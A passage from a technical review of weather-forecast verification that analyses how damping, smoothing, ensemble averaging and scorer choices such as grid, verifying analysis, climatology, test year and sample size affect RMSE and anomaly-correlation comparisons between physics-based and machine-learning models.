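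With F = A and an ACC of 0.6, the RMSE is 0.89A. Shrinking all the forecast anomalies to 60% of their size lowers the RMSE to 0.80A but leaves the ACC at 0.6. The table gives the effect at other levels of skill.

| ACC | RMSE with full anomalies (F = A) | RMSE after the best damping (F = ACC × A) | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.45A | 0.44A | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.63A | 0.60A | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.89A | 0.80A | 11% |
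| 0.5 | 1.00A | 0.87A | 13% |
| 0.3 | 1.18A | 0.95A | 19% |
| 0 | 1.41A | 1.00A | 29% |

Goeber and Wilson call this "hedging" in *Why, when a model resolution is improved* and point out that there is much less room for it when the correlation is high. It hardly matters for Z500 at two days, but at eight or ten days its effect on RMSE can exceed the differences that modellers compete over. The damping factor need not be well chosen. With an ACC of 0.6, any factor between 0.2 and 1 gives a lower RMSE than the undamped forecast, so even cutting the forecast anomalies to a quarter of their size would improve the score.

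Whether low activity is a fault depends on what the forecast is for. ECMWF's 2015 guide treats it as bad in a model, which should behave like the atmosphere, but good in a product processed for end users, who benefit from smaller errors. The RMSE is a valid measure of expected squared error in both cases, but it is a mistake to read a lower RMSE as evidence that a model's forecast contains more information about the coming weather. If two forecasts have the same uncentred ACC against the same verifying field, the identity implies that any difference in their RMSE comes from a difference in their activity.

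Bonavita and Geer propose splitting the RMSE to make such changes visible. They divide the forecast anomaly into a part along the true anomaly, of length F·ACC, and a part at right angles to it, of length F√(1 − ACC²). The information error is the difference between F·ACC and A, and the noise error is the length of the part at right angles. Their squares add up to the squared RMSE. In the example with an ACC of 0.6, damping reduces the noise error from 0.80A to 0.48A but raises the information error from 0.40A to 0.64A. Bonavita and Geer argue that a lower RMSE indicates a better forecast only if the information error has not risen.

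That is a useful warning sign, but the information error can't be used as a score on its own. Increasing the same forecast's anomalies by two thirds would reduce the information error to zero but raise the noise error to 1.33A.

### Potential and actual skill

The standard analysis of what the ACC leaves out is Murphy and Epstein's *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (1989). They used a skill score against climatology, 1 − MSE/MSE(climatology), where MSE is the mean squared error. The score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one as accurate as climatology. They split it into terms for the ACC, two kinds of bias, and the difference between the historical climatology and the sample average.

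The decomposition follows from the centred form of the identity. Let r be the centred ACC, Sf and So the standard deviations of the forecast and verifying anomalies, and Mf and Mo their means:

skill = [ r² − (r − Sf/So)² − ((Mf − Mo)/So)² + (Mo/So)² ] / [ 1 + (Mo/So)² ]

The term r² is the skill the forecast would have if nothing else were wrong. The next term is the conditional bias, an error that depends on what the forecast predicts. It is zero only when Sf = r·So, the optimum damping from above. The term in Mf − Mo is the unconditional bias, such as the error of a model that is too warm everywhere. The last term, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator, measures how far the verifying fields were from normal on average. Climatology is a poor forecast in an abnormal period, so it is easier to beat.

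For the six-point example, r² is 0.54 and the actual skill is 0.52. That forecast was fairly close to its optimum damping because its anomalies were smaller than the real ones. A forecast with full-sized anomalies, no mean bias and an ACC of 0.6 falls further short of its potential skill of 0.36, since its actual skill is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. With an ACC of 0.5, the same kind of forecast has a skill of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

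Murphy and Epstein therefore concluded that the squared ACC measures potential skill, not actual skill. They applied the decomposition to a small sample of geopotential forecasts from the MRF, a US global model of the time, for lead times of one to ten days. They found that after about day 4, actual skill was considerably below potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. They describe this loss as the penalty for keeping weather features in the forecast map that are no longer predictable.

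"Bias" may be a misleading word for this. If a model has exactly the right activity and an ACC of 0.6, the real anomaly will average +6 K when the model predicts +10 K, so its warm forecasts look too warm and its cold forecasts too cold. ECMWF's 2015 guide lists this pattern under "false systematic errors" and explains it as regression to the mean, because a strong predicted anomaly that is slightly out of place will usually verify against something weaker. Even a perfect model would show the pattern if it started from an imperfect analysis. Both descriptions, bias and regression to the mean, are correct, but they lead to different actions. A statistician who issues the forecast should shrink the anomalies, but a modeller who weakened the model's storms to get the same effect would make the model worse.

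The squared ACC never replaced the ACC in routine use, as Bonavita and Geer note. Squaring does not change the ranking of forecasts with positive ACCs, but it makes their skill look smaller. An ACC of 0.6 corresponds to removing at most 36% of climatology's squared error, although it sounds like more than half of a perfect forecast. Murphy later concluded, in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance* (1995), that neither a correlation nor its square is an adequate basis for firm conclusions about forecast performance.

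### Partial correlation as an alternative

Another objection concerns the climatology itself. Radok and Brown (1993), in *Anomaly correlation and an alternative*, considered a predicted and a verifying time series and pointed out that their anomaly correlation mixes several things: the direct correlation between the series, the correlation of each with the climatology, and the variance of the climatology. Writing out the covariance of the anomalies shows how:

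cov(f − c, o − c) = cov(f, o) − cov(f, c) − cov(o, c) + var(c)

The last term, var(c), is always positive because the same climatology c is subtracted from both the forecast and the verifying values. If both follow the climatology one for one, each of the middle terms equals −var(c), and the sum reduces to the covariance of the true departures from normal. Otherwise, part of var(c) remains in the sum and appears as agreement between the forecast and verifying values.

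In an extreme case, f and o each have a variance of 1 and a direct correlation of r, and c is uncorrelated with both and has variance v. The anomaly correlation is then (r + v)/(1 + v). With v = 0.2, a forecast with no skill scores 0.17, and one with a direct correlation of 0.6 scores 0.67. Sampling noise in a climatology from only a few years can raise the anomaly correlation in the same way, because the same noise enters both anomalies.

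Radok and Brown preferred the partial correlation. As the Glossary of Meteorology's *Partial correlation* entry defines it, this is the correlation between what is left of two variables after a regression of each on the same third variable, in this case the climatology. With rfo, rfc and roc for the three ordinary correlations:

partial correlation = (rfo − rfc·roc) / √((1 − rfc²)(1 − roc²))

The ACC subtracts the climatology itself from both series, whereas the partial correlation subtracts the multiple of the climatology that best fits each series. In the extreme case above, the best multiple is zero, so the partial correlation equals r.

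This flexibility can hide model errors. If a model's seasonal cycle is only half as strong as the real one, the regression removes the error before the comparison. The ACC would reflect at least part of it, because half of the seasonal cycle would remain in the forecast anomalies. The partial correlation also depends on coefficients fitted to the evaluated sample, and it is just as insensitive to damping as the ACC. For spatial maps with a good seasonal climatology, its practical gain over the ACC is probably small.

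### The double penalty

A forecast can have the right activity and still score badly because its features are in the wrong place. The simplest case is a single wave. Let the true anomaly along a circle of latitude be a·cos(x) and the forecast a·cos(x − δ), the same wave displaced by a phase angle δ. Averaging the product over a full wavelength gives ½a²·cos δ. Both fields have a squared activity of ½a², so the ACC is simply cos δ, and the identity gives:

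RMSE² = a²(1 − cos δ)

Leaving out the wave gives a squared error of ½a². Including the displaced wave gives a smaller error only when cos δ is above 0.5, so the displacement must be less than 60 degrees, or a sixth of a wavelength. That limit is 500 km for a wave 3,000 km long and 50 km for a rain band that repeats every 300 km.

| Displacement in wavelengths | ACC | RMSE relative to no wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
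| 1/12 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 1/6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 1/2 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

A displaced wave can be further out of position under the ACC than under the RMSE before it scores worse than a forecast with no wave. If a forecast with no wave is given an ACC of zero, the limit for the ACC is a quarter of a wavelength.

Some descriptions overstate how large the phase error must be before a forecast wave scores worse than no wave. ECMWF's 2015 guide puts the threshold at half a wavelength, but by then the wave's RMSE is already double that of a forecast with no wave.

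The name "double penalty" is easiest to understand for an isolated storm. If the forecast storm and the real one do not overlap, the squared error counts the full storm twice, once where it occurred and once where the forecast put it. If the forecast has no storm, the squared error includes only the missed one, so the RMSE is lower by a factor of √2. The RMSE of climatology is lower than the saturated RMSE by the same factor.

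Goeber and Wilson, of the UK Met Office, consider two neighbouring areas of equal size, where rain with sharp edges and an intensity of 1 falls in only one. A forecast that puts all the rain in the wrong area has an RMSE of 1. Predicting no rain gives 0.71, and predicting an intensity of ½ in both areas gives 0.50. To beat that last forecast, which has no detail, a sharp forecast must cover more than three quarters of the real rain area. They also combine a long wave with a short pulse to imitate a front inside a larger weather system. Once the displacement exceeds about a fifth of the short wavelength, a forecast without the front has the lower RMSE.

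The penalty for misplacing a wave by a fixed distance rises steeply as the wavelength gets shorter, because the same distance is a larger phase angle δ, and 1 − cos δ is close to δ²/2 when δ is small. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, calculate that the penalty for a 50 km error is 1,600 times as large for a wave of about 200 km as for one of about 8,000 km. That figure relies on the small-angle approximation, which does not hold for the shorter wave because 50 km is a quarter of its wavelength. The exact formula gives about 1,300. Both figures assume waves of equal amplitude, but real small-scale waves in Z500 are far weaker than the planetary ones, which is one reason the double penalty is less visible in Z500 than in rain or surface wind.

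One way around the problem is to measure displacement separately. Hoffman and colleagues introduced a method for this in 1995, described in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*. It divides the error, which the RMSE combines into a single number, into a part due to misplaced features and a remainder.

### Why the average of all outcomes scores best

A forecaster usually knows only that a wave might be 400 km out of place. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then the conditional mean, the average of all possible outcomes given what is known when the forecast starts.

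Let X stand for everything known at the start, Y for the value that will occur at some point, m for the average of Y given X, and g for any forecast made from X. Write the error as Y − g = (Y − m) + (m − g) and square it. The average is:

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²] + 2·E[(Y − m)(m − g)]

Here E means the average over all possible situations and outcomes. For a given X, m − g is a fixed number and Y − m averages to zero, so the last term is zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The middle term is never negative and is zero only if g = m. This holds at every grid point, so it also holds for any area-weighted sum.

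In the earlier example, a low of depth D is equally likely to be over Ireland or over Denmark. A forecast that puts the low in one place has a squared error, summed over the two places, of 0 half the time and 2D² the other half, which averages D². A forecast of no low always has an error of D². A forecast of a low of half the depth at both places always has an error of ¼D² + ¼D² = ½D². Its expected squared error is half that of the forecast that picks one place, even though it is always wrong and the other is exactly right half the time.

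The conditional mean m has lower activity than the atmosphere. The total variance of the weather is the variance of m plus the average variance that remains once X is known, so the variance of m is lower by that remainder. Garg and colleagues state that, at each spatial scale, the variance missing from the best forecast equals the unpredictable variance. Training a machine-learning model to minimise squared error therefore favours smooth fields, whatever the model's design. This does not apply to a physics-based model, because nobody fits its equations to the average of possible futures.

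### The same forecast also has the best correlation

Since the ACC does not respond to damping, it might seem immune to all this. It is not. Let g, m and Y now be anomalies. For a given X, g is fixed, so the average of g·Y equals the average of g·m. The pooled correlation of g with the truth is therefore E[g·m] / √(E[g²]·E[Y²]). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that E[g·m] cannot exceed √(E[g²]·E[m²]), so:

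pooled ACC ≤ √(E[m²] / E[Y²])

Only the conditional mean and its positive multiples reach this limit. Their ACC equals the activity of the conditional mean divided by A, so the conditional mean is already damped by the right amount to minimize RMSE.

The proof applies to the pooled ACC. If a benchmark instead averages the ACCs of single cases, the best forecast is a slightly different average of the possible maps, with each map's anomalies first scaled to the same activity. The two averages are nearly the same when all the possible maps for a date are about equally active.

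The mean of an ensemble estimates the conditional mean. In an ideal ensemble, the members and the real atmosphere are independent draws from the same distribution of outcomes, with variance σ². A single member's error combines two independent deviations from the distribution's mean, its own and the atmosphere's, so its expected squared error is 2σ². The error of a very large ensemble's mean comes only from the atmosphere's deviation, so its expected squared error is σ². Its RMSE is therefore 1/√2, or 71%, of a single member's RMSE at every lead time. With 50 members, the expected squared error of the mean is σ²(1 + 1/50), and the ratio still rounds to 71%.

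Similarly, the pooled ACC of the ensemble mean is the square root of a single member's, so when the members are at 0.36, the mean is still at 0.6. In ECMWF's real ensemble between July 2023 and June 2024, the mean had the same Z500 ACC at day 9 as an individual perturbed member had at day 7, according to ECMWF's user guide. This gain does not require a better model or better observations.

Averaging forecasts lowers RMSE even when they have no skill. Two unrelated forecasts with full activity each have an RMSE of 1.41A, and their average has an RMSE of 1.22A. The two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as ECMWF's 2015 guide points out, because both errors contain the same verifying field. A correlation of that size between two models' errors is therefore not evidence of a shared flaw.

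Bonavita and Geer compared ECMWF's ensemble mean with its control forecast for Z500 in the northern extratropics. At day 10, the mean had an ACC above 0.7 and the control about 0.6. The mean had almost exactly the activity that gives the lowest error for its ACC, as the theory predicts for a good ensemble. But the length of the forecast anomaly along the true one, F·ACC, was smaller for the mean (549 m²/s²) than for the control (626 m²/s²). They concluded that the control has more fundamental skill, and that the mean scores better because its activity is reduced.

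The algebra supports only part of this conclusion. Lower activity explains some of the mean's advantage in RMSE, but it cannot by itself raise the ACC. Bonavita and Geer define a kind of skill that no post-processing can improve, but F·ACC cannot measure it, because amplifying the anomalies raises F·ACC in proportion. Their figures imply an activity of about 1,040 m²/s² for the control and at most 780 for the mean. If the mean were scaled up to the control's activity, its F·ACC would be at least 730, well above the control's. The mean's pattern carries more information about the large-scale flow than the control's, although the mean does not closely resemble any real weather map.

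### Smoothing some scales more than others

The ensemble mean has a higher ACC than its members because averaging cancels small features, which are in different places in each member, but preserves predictable large-scale waves, which are in nearly the same place in every member.

Subich and colleagues make this precise by splitting each map into spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Contributions from different wavelengths do not interact in the mean squared error, so the identity applies to each wavelength band k separately:

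RMSE² = Σₖ (Fₖ² + Aₖ² − 2·Fₖ·Aₖ·ρₖ)

Fₖ and Aₖ are the activities in band k, and ρₖ is the correlation in that band, also called coherence. The squared error is lowest when Fₖ = ρₖ·Aₖ in every band. Correlation usually falls as wavelength shortens, so the forecast with the lowest squared error keeps most of the large waves and little of the fine detail.

Suppose large scales account for 80% of the variance and the forecast predicts them with a correlation of 0.9, while small scales account for the other 20% and are unpredictable. The true activity is 1.

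| Forecast | Activity | ACC | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scales at full strength | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| All scales damped to 72% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Small scales removed | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Small scales removed, large scales damped to 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Uniform damping lowers the RMSE somewhat and does not change the ACC. Removing the small scales lowers the RMSE more and also raises the ACC, even though the forecast of the large scales is identical. Comparing two models by ACC therefore guards well against uniform damping but not against selective smoothing.

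Useful detail can lower the ACC. When a band of scales contributes only a little of the variance, adding it at full strength raises the ACC only if its correlation is more than about half that of the rest of the forecast. For example, if the large scales have a correlation of 0.9, adding small-scale features with a correlation of 0.4 would lower the score, even though they contain real information about where fronts and rain bands will be. If the model predicted these features at reduced strength, they would lower the score less or even raise it.

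## How scoring choices change the result for the same forecasts

A published score depends on the forecasts and on the scorer's choice of averaging method, grid, points, dates, verifying field and climatology. Scoring the same forecasts twice, with only one choice changed, shows how much that choice matters. Some choices change every model's score by nearly the same factor, so they mislead only readers who compare numbers from different papers. Others favour one kind of model and can change the ranking.

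### Averaging, grid and mask

Rasp and colleagues found a difference of less than 2% between taking the square root before and after averaging over forecasts. This mainly affects absolute values, because RMSEs tend to vary by similar amounts in models forecasting the same weather. But it can change which of two similar models scores better. In the earlier example, with RMSEs of 1 K and 3 K, averaging the RMSEs gave 2 K and taking the root at the end gave 2.24 K. A rival model with an RMSE of 2.02 K in every case would narrowly lose under the first method and clearly win under the second.

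Weather models sometimes fail on different days. Rasp and colleagues plotted the RMSE of six-day forecasts over Europe through 2020. Around 19 March, physics-based and machine-learning models failed together. On 11 August, HRES and the ECMWF ensemble did badly while the machine-learning models did well, and on some other dates only machine-learning models failed. Averaging the squared errors over all dates before taking the square root penalises such failures more heavily than averaging the RMSEs of individual days. It also gives more weight to winter. Five-day forecast errors in 500 hPa height over the northern extratropics range from about 20 m in summer to 65 m in winter, so a bad winter day counts more than ten times as much as a good summer day when the errors are squared, but only about three times as much in an average of RMSEs.

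The choice of grid affects the scores more than the ranking of models. Rasp and colleagues scored the same forecasts at several resolutions and found that absolute values can differ significantly, while the relative differences between models stay consistent. Averaging fine cells into 1.5-degree cells removes small-scale errors before they are squared. This removes little of the error in five-day Z500 forecasts, because those errors typically cover areas at least 1,000 km across. A common coarse grid also avoids penalising models that produce only coarse output, but it gives high-resolution models no credit for correct detail finer than the grid.

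Differences in resolution can still affect scores after regridding. In the 2020 scores, the ECMWF ensemble mean has a large error in 2 m temperature at lead time zero, before forecast errors have had time to grow. Rasp and colleagues trace it to the ensemble's 0.2-degree grid, which was coarser than the 0.1-degree grid of the verifying analysis. The error disappeared after ECMWF upgraded the ensemble's resolution.

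Rasp and colleagues give reasons for masking points below ground but don't report scores with and without the mask. As a rough estimate, suppose the mask removes 5% of the area and a model's mean squared error there is twice that elsewhere. Including those points would raise the model's RMSE by 2.5%. The RMSE of a second model whose errors are no larger there than elsewhere would not change, so the mask would shift the comparison by 2.5%. This applies to low levels such as 850 hPa. Hardly any ground reaches 500 hPa, so the mask barely affects Z500 scores.

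### The evaluation year

Scoring a different year also changes the forecasts, so it tests the robustness of the results rather than the effect of rescoring the same forecasts. Rasp and colleagues scored 2018 as well as 2020, found only small relative differences, and concluded that the results hold for these metrics. They also compared defining the year by the dates on which forecasts start with defining it by the dates they describe, and found a negligible difference.

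Absolute values are less stable because some years are easier to predict. ECMWF once examined a period in which each new model version did better in its tests than the last, but the operational scores of HRES did not reflect the improvement. According to its report, other influences on the scores include the predictability of the atmosphere and the characteristics of the score itself. Comparing one model's score in 2018 with another's in 2020 therefore mixes differences between the models with differences in the weather. Bias is even more sensitive to the choice of year. Siberia had persistent heat in 2020, and every model that Rasp and colleagues scored was too cold there.

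The choice of test year also determines which machine-learning models can be compared fairly. Ryan Keisler trained the graph neural network he published in 2022 on years that included 2018 and reserved 2020 for testing, so a score for 2018 would partly reflect how well the model fits its training data. According to Google Research, a more recent model, WeatherMesh 4, was trained on 1971–2019 and 2021–2023, then tested on 2020. Its training data excluded the test year but included later years, which would not be available for a live forecast. GenCast, a machine-learning ensemble from Google DeepMind, avoids both problems by using a separate version for each test year, trained only on data up to the end of the previous year.

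### ERA5 or the model's own analysis

The choice of verifying field can change a ranking at short lead times. HRES starts from the operational analysis, which differs slightly from ERA5, so it has an error at time zero when scored against ERA5, while a machine-learning model that starts from ERA5 does not. Rasp and colleagues therefore score HRES against its own analysis. Their website labels the two kinds of score "vs Analysis" and "vs ERA5".

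They also scored HRES both ways. The gap was largest in the first days and shrank later, which simple algebra explains. Let E be the RMSE against the model's own analysis and D the root mean square difference between the two verifying fields. If the two are unrelated, the RMSE against the other field is:

RMSE = √(E² + D²)

Suppose D is 20 m²/s² for Z500. A one-day RMSE of 50 m²/s² then rises to 54, or 8%, while a five-day RMSE of 300 rises by only 0.2%. For 2 m temperature, Rasp and colleagues found that differences persist at longer lead times, probably because of a bias between the operational analysis and ERA5. If D were 0.8 K, an RMSE of 2 K would still rise by 8%.

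Scoring each model against its own analysis also has a weakness. It makes the error at time zero exactly zero, although every analysis contains errors, and a short forecast shares some of those errors with the analysis used to score it. Definitions of the analysis also differ. Rasp and colleagues use the state from which HRES starts, whereas ECMWF's official analysis includes one more step of surface data assimilation. They expect the difference to matter mostly for surface temperature just after the forecast starts, and advise against drawing strong conclusions from scores at very short lead times.

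Weather stations offer a common reference, but the mismatch between a station and a grid-cell average adds the same amount to every model's mean square error, which makes the relative differences between models' scores smaller. If two models have errors of 1.0 and 1.1 K and the mismatch is 1.0 K, their scores become 1.41 and 1.49 K, so a 10% difference shrinks to 5%. ECMWF warns in its guide that verification against analyses and against observations can give different results.

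### ERA5's look-ahead and the start time

ERA5 takes in observations in 12-hour windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC, so its analyses for 00 and 12 UTC have a nine-hour look-ahead. Its analyses for 06 and 18 UTC have a look-ahead of only three hours, the same as that of ECMWF's operational analysis.

A forecast that starts from ERA5 at 00 UTC uses information that was not available at that time. GraphCast's developers measured the benefit by comparing forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC with those started at 06 and 18 UTC. Rasp and colleagues report that the 00 and 12 UTC forecasts had an RMSE up to 5% lower. An advantage of that size can reverse a close ranking against HRES, which does not have it.

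Switching every comparison to 06 and 18 UTC could put HRES at a disadvantage, because the operational analyses for those hours come from fewer data assimilation cycles. In 2020, HRES forecasts from those hours also ended after 3.75 days. Rasp and colleagues kept 00 and 12 UTC, mainly because important baselines existed only for those hours. For one of these baselines, the "ERA5 forecasts", ECMWF ran the 2016 version of its physics-based model from ERA5 states, on a grid like that of many machine-learning models. This baseline offers another way to make a fair comparison, because it has the same look-ahead and the same verifying field as a machine-learning model started from ERA5. However, its model version is older than the HRES of 2020.

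The assimilation windows also affect the shape of score curves. When Rasp and colleagues plotted RMSE relative to HRES every six hours, the curves for the machine-learning models zigzagged. From 00 to 06 UTC, the target stays within one assimilation window, so a model only has to reproduce the version of the IFS inside ERA5. Between 06 and 12 UTC, a new window begins and new observations shift the analysis, which is harder to predict. For forecasts started at 06 or 18 UTC, the zigzag would be reversed. *GraphCast* and other papers that score only every 12 hours show a smooth curve because they include only every second point. Rankings at 6 or 18 hours are therefore not directly comparable with rankings at 12 or 24 hours.

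### Climatology and pooled climates

The choice of climatology affects only the ACC, and the largest effect comes from leaving the seasonal cycle in the anomalies, as the toy grid showed. A warming trend within the reference period has a similar but much weaker effect. At a warming rate of about 0.2 K per decade, temperatures in 2020 would be about 0.3 K above WeatherBench 2's climatology on average.

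By the formula used earlier for the seasonal cycle, warmth shared by both fields raises an uncentred ACC of 0.60 to only 0.604 where anomalies are typically 3 K. In a tropical region with typical anomalies of 1 K, it raises the score to 0.63. The ranking changes only if some models lose the warmth as the forecast proceeds.

The same trend makes climatology easier to beat as a reference forecast. Rasp and colleagues found that the probability scores of two ensembles levelled off for some variables towards the end of two weeks, while still better than climatology's. They suggest warming over the 30 years, an imperfect climatology and real remaining skill as possible reasons.

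Combining places with different climates can produce much larger effects. Hamill and Juras, who used two imaginary islands to show how false skill arises, also tested real forecasts of rain over the contiguous United States. They scored forecasts, made one to two days ahead, of whether more than 5 mm would fall, for January and February of 1979–2003. They used the equitable threat score, which takes correct "yes" forecasts as a share of all cases where the event was forecast or occurred, after removing the hits expected by chance. Counting all grid points together gave 0.415. Sorting the points into six groups by how often such rain falls, then averaging the groups' scores, gave about 0.28 for the same forecasts. Most grid points on their own scored far below 0.415.

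A second island experiment isolates the cause. Forecasts and observations were unrelated on one island and had a correlation of 0.9 on the other, where Hamill and Juras varied how much the temperature fluctuated. The event was a temperature more than 2 units above the mean.

| Standard deviation on the skilful island | Score, unskilful island | Score, skilful island | Score, both pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
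| 1 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Because its fluctuations were larger, the island with skilful forecasts had far more events and accounted for nearly all the hits, so the other island had almost no effect on the result.

For the ACC, a proper climatology removes the false skill that comes from different averages, but a global score still mainly reflects the places where the weather varies most. For example, two regions of equal area might have typical anomalies of 3 K and 1 K, with forecast anomalies of the same typical size. An ACC of 0.9 in the first region and 0 in the second then gives 0.81 overall. If the two regional scores are swapped, the overall ACC is 0.09.

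Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each climate separately if the sample is large enough, since small subsets give noisy scores. They also propose checking, before any comparison, that a forecast of climatology scores as having no skill.

### What a global mean hides

A global RMSE has the same imbalance. The tropics between 20°S and 20°N cover 34% of the Earth's surface, but geopotential varies little there. If the Z500 RMSE is 350 m²/s² outside the tropics and 100 m²/s² within them, the global value is 290 m²/s². Halving the tropical error would be a large improvement for forecasters there, but it would lower the global RMSE by only 1.5%, to 286 m²/s². Garg and colleagues include RMSE by latitude in their evaluation to go beyond such global figures.

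In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) divided the Earth more finely. They scored the 2020 WeatherBench 2 forecasts of Z500 and T850 from six machine-learning models against ERA5, grouping the results by country or territory (231), world region (23), national income group (four), and land or water. For each grouping, they reported the largest difference in RMSE between any two groups. The values for GraphCast show how these gaps grow.

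| Division | T850, 12 hours (K) | T850, 3 days (K) | T850, 10 days (K) | Z500, 3 days (m²/s²) | Z500, 10 days (m²/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country or territory | 0.53 | 1.07 | 4.51 | 150 | 1,274 |
| World region | 0.25 | 0.56 | 4.08 | 120 | 1,025 |
| Income group | 0.06 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 75 | 578 |
| Land or water | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 21 | 140 |

Using more groups naturally produces larger extremes, but the growth with lead time largely remained after outliers were removed. From 48 hours onwards, all six models had larger errors in richer countries for both variables, but at 12 hours, four of the six had their largest errors in low-income countries.

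Masi and Balestriero treat a difference in RMSE between groups as unfairness, but this is doubtful because many low-income countries lie in the tropics, where the weather varies little, and many rich countries lie in the stormier middle latitudes. A larger RMSE in Norway than in Uganda does not show that the forecasts are less useful in Norway. Dividing each group's RMSE by the RMSE of climatology would better show who gets useful forecasts.

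The same objection applies to their ranking of models. FuXi, a Chinese machine-learning model, had the smallest gaps beyond about a week, but damping the anomalies would produce the same pattern. Once a forecast has no skill, damping can lower its RMSE by 29% everywhere, which also shrinks the gap between a region with variable weather and a calm one by 29%. The country-by-country scores are still useful for choosing among models within one country, where every model is scored on the same weather.

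Masi and Balestriero also compute cell areas for a slightly flattened Earth instead of the usual sphere. They report that assuming a sphere overstates the weight of the cells nearest the poles by 0.7% on a 1.5-degree grid and by 504% on a 0.25-degree grid. The second figure cannot be due to flattening, which changes cell areas by less than about 1% on any grid. The correction hardly affects a global score because the polar rows carry almost no weight.

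### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Even when two models are scored in the same way, a small difference between their scores may be due to chance. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (2015), a memorandum by Alan Geer, is the standard treatment of this problem at ECMWF. Many useful improvements to a forecasting system change medium-range scores by less than 0.5%, equivalent to about half an hour of lead time, but with 60 forecasts, a change in the five-day score must exceed 1% to be significant at the 95% level.

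Geer's test uses paired differences. For each start time, subtract one model's RMSE from the other's, which requires a separate RMSE for every case. Hard and easy days affect both models, so most of that variation cancels. If the n differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the 95% interval is approximately:

d ± 1.96·k·s/√n

The factor k corrects for correlation between successive cases. In Geer's experiments, the RMSEs of five-day forecasts started 12 hours apart had a correlation of 0.76, because predictable and unpredictable spells last for days. The paired differences had a correlation of only 0.15 at 12 hours and 0.07 at 24 hours, but this still required a k of about 1.22. Starting forecasts only once a day reduces the correlation but increases the time needed to detect a 0.5% difference from 212 days to 327.

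Geer tested how often chance differences look like improvements by running ECMWF's system three times over a period of two and a half years, producing 1,885 forecasts each time. One run was the control, and another left out one of seven satellite instruments of the same type. The third changed only the number of computer processors, which affects nothing but rounding errors. Removing the instrument raised the five-day error in 500 hPa height over the northern extratropics by 0.18 m, or about 0.5%, while s was 1.76 m. This increase was clearly significant over the full period. Geer then divided the record into 31 blocks of 60 forecasts and applied the test without the correction k. Removing the instrument made a significant difference in five blocks, and changing the number of processors did so in three.

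Geer's corrected estimate is that it takes 424 forecasts to detect a 0.5% difference at day 5. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting a 1% difference takes about a quarter as many, or 106 (53 days at two forecasts a day). These numbers apply to two nearly identical systems with a resolution of about 40 km. In later tests at about 15 km, s was roughly twice as large, which quadruples the number of forecasts needed. The table scales Geer's estimate to other sample sizes.

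| Number of forecasts, two a day | Smallest significant difference | The same if s is twice as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 106 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 424 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 732 (the year 2020) | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Models with different designs probably differ more from day to day than two versions of the IFS, so the last column is the safer guide, and even that may be optimistic. Garg and colleagues scored ten machine-learning models on 30 dates spread over four seasons. This spacing removes most of the correlation between dates, but 30 cases still leave a margin of nearly 2%, even for systems as similar as Geer's. The order of neighbouring models in such a ranking may therefore be due to chance.

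Large tables of scores also increase the risk of a false positive, because each additional test adds another chance of one. Scores for different levels and neighbouring lead times are strongly related, so Geer counts only about four independent results per experiment in the extratropical troposphere. Three experiments then amount to 12 tests, with nearly an even chance that at least one shows a significant difference where none exists. Keeping the overall risk at 5% requires confidence intervals 46% wider.

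These intervals apply to the period the forecasts come from. A full year of paired scores can show convincingly that one model beat another in 2020, but it contains only one winter in each hemisphere and one sequence of slow changes in the oceans. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that evaluations have so far covered at most a few years, and urge caution given the time scales of atmospheric processes. The same caution applies to physics-based models.

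Bröcker and colleagues recommend bootstrapping and cross-validation over several years. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the existing cases, with repeats allowed, to measure how much the score difference varies. Drawing blocks of consecutive days preserves the correlation between them. However, resampling 2020 only covers weather that occurred that year. Cross-validation covers other years by training a model repeatedly, each time holding back different years and testing on them, but this requires a new training run each time.

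## Experiments that change how smooth a forecast is

According to the algebra, smoothing lowers the RMSE, and removing only the unpredictable scales also raises the ACC. The simplest test on real forecasts is to average an ensemble, which smooths the forecast without changing the model.

### The ensemble mean against HRES

In the 2020 scores of Rasp and colleagues, the mean of ECMWF's 50 perturbed ensemble members has a lower RMSE than HRES from about day 2 for pressure and temperature, and from about 12 hours for wind and humidity. Wind and humidity vary more over short distances, and small features become unpredictable first, so averaging lowers the RMSE sooner for these two variables.

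The mean of an ideal ensemble would have an RMSE 29% lower than any of its members at every lead time. The ensemble mean takes longer to outperform HRES because HRES starts from the unaltered analysis, while each member starts from one that ECMWF has deliberately perturbed. At first the perturbations grow roughly in proportion to their initial size, so opposite ones cancel in the average, and the mean stays close to an unperturbed forecast. In 2020, HRES also had twice the ensemble's resolution. The mean starts to score better than HRES once the members put the same features in different places.

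Single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and NeuralGCM have a lower RMSE than the ensemble mean until sometime between day 3 and day 6, depending on the variable. After that, the ensemble mean has the lowest RMSE, although it is not a weather state that could occur.

### What power spectra show

A power spectrum shows how much of a field's variance comes from each wavelength. Rasp and colleagues compute it along circles of latitude between 30 and 60 degrees in both hemispheres. They write the values along each circle as a sum of waves, and the power of each wave is proportional to its squared amplitude. The wavenumber is the number of complete waves around the circle. Other papers use spherical harmonics, for which the wavelength is roughly the Earth's circumference divided by the wavenumber, so wavenumber 100 means about 400 km.

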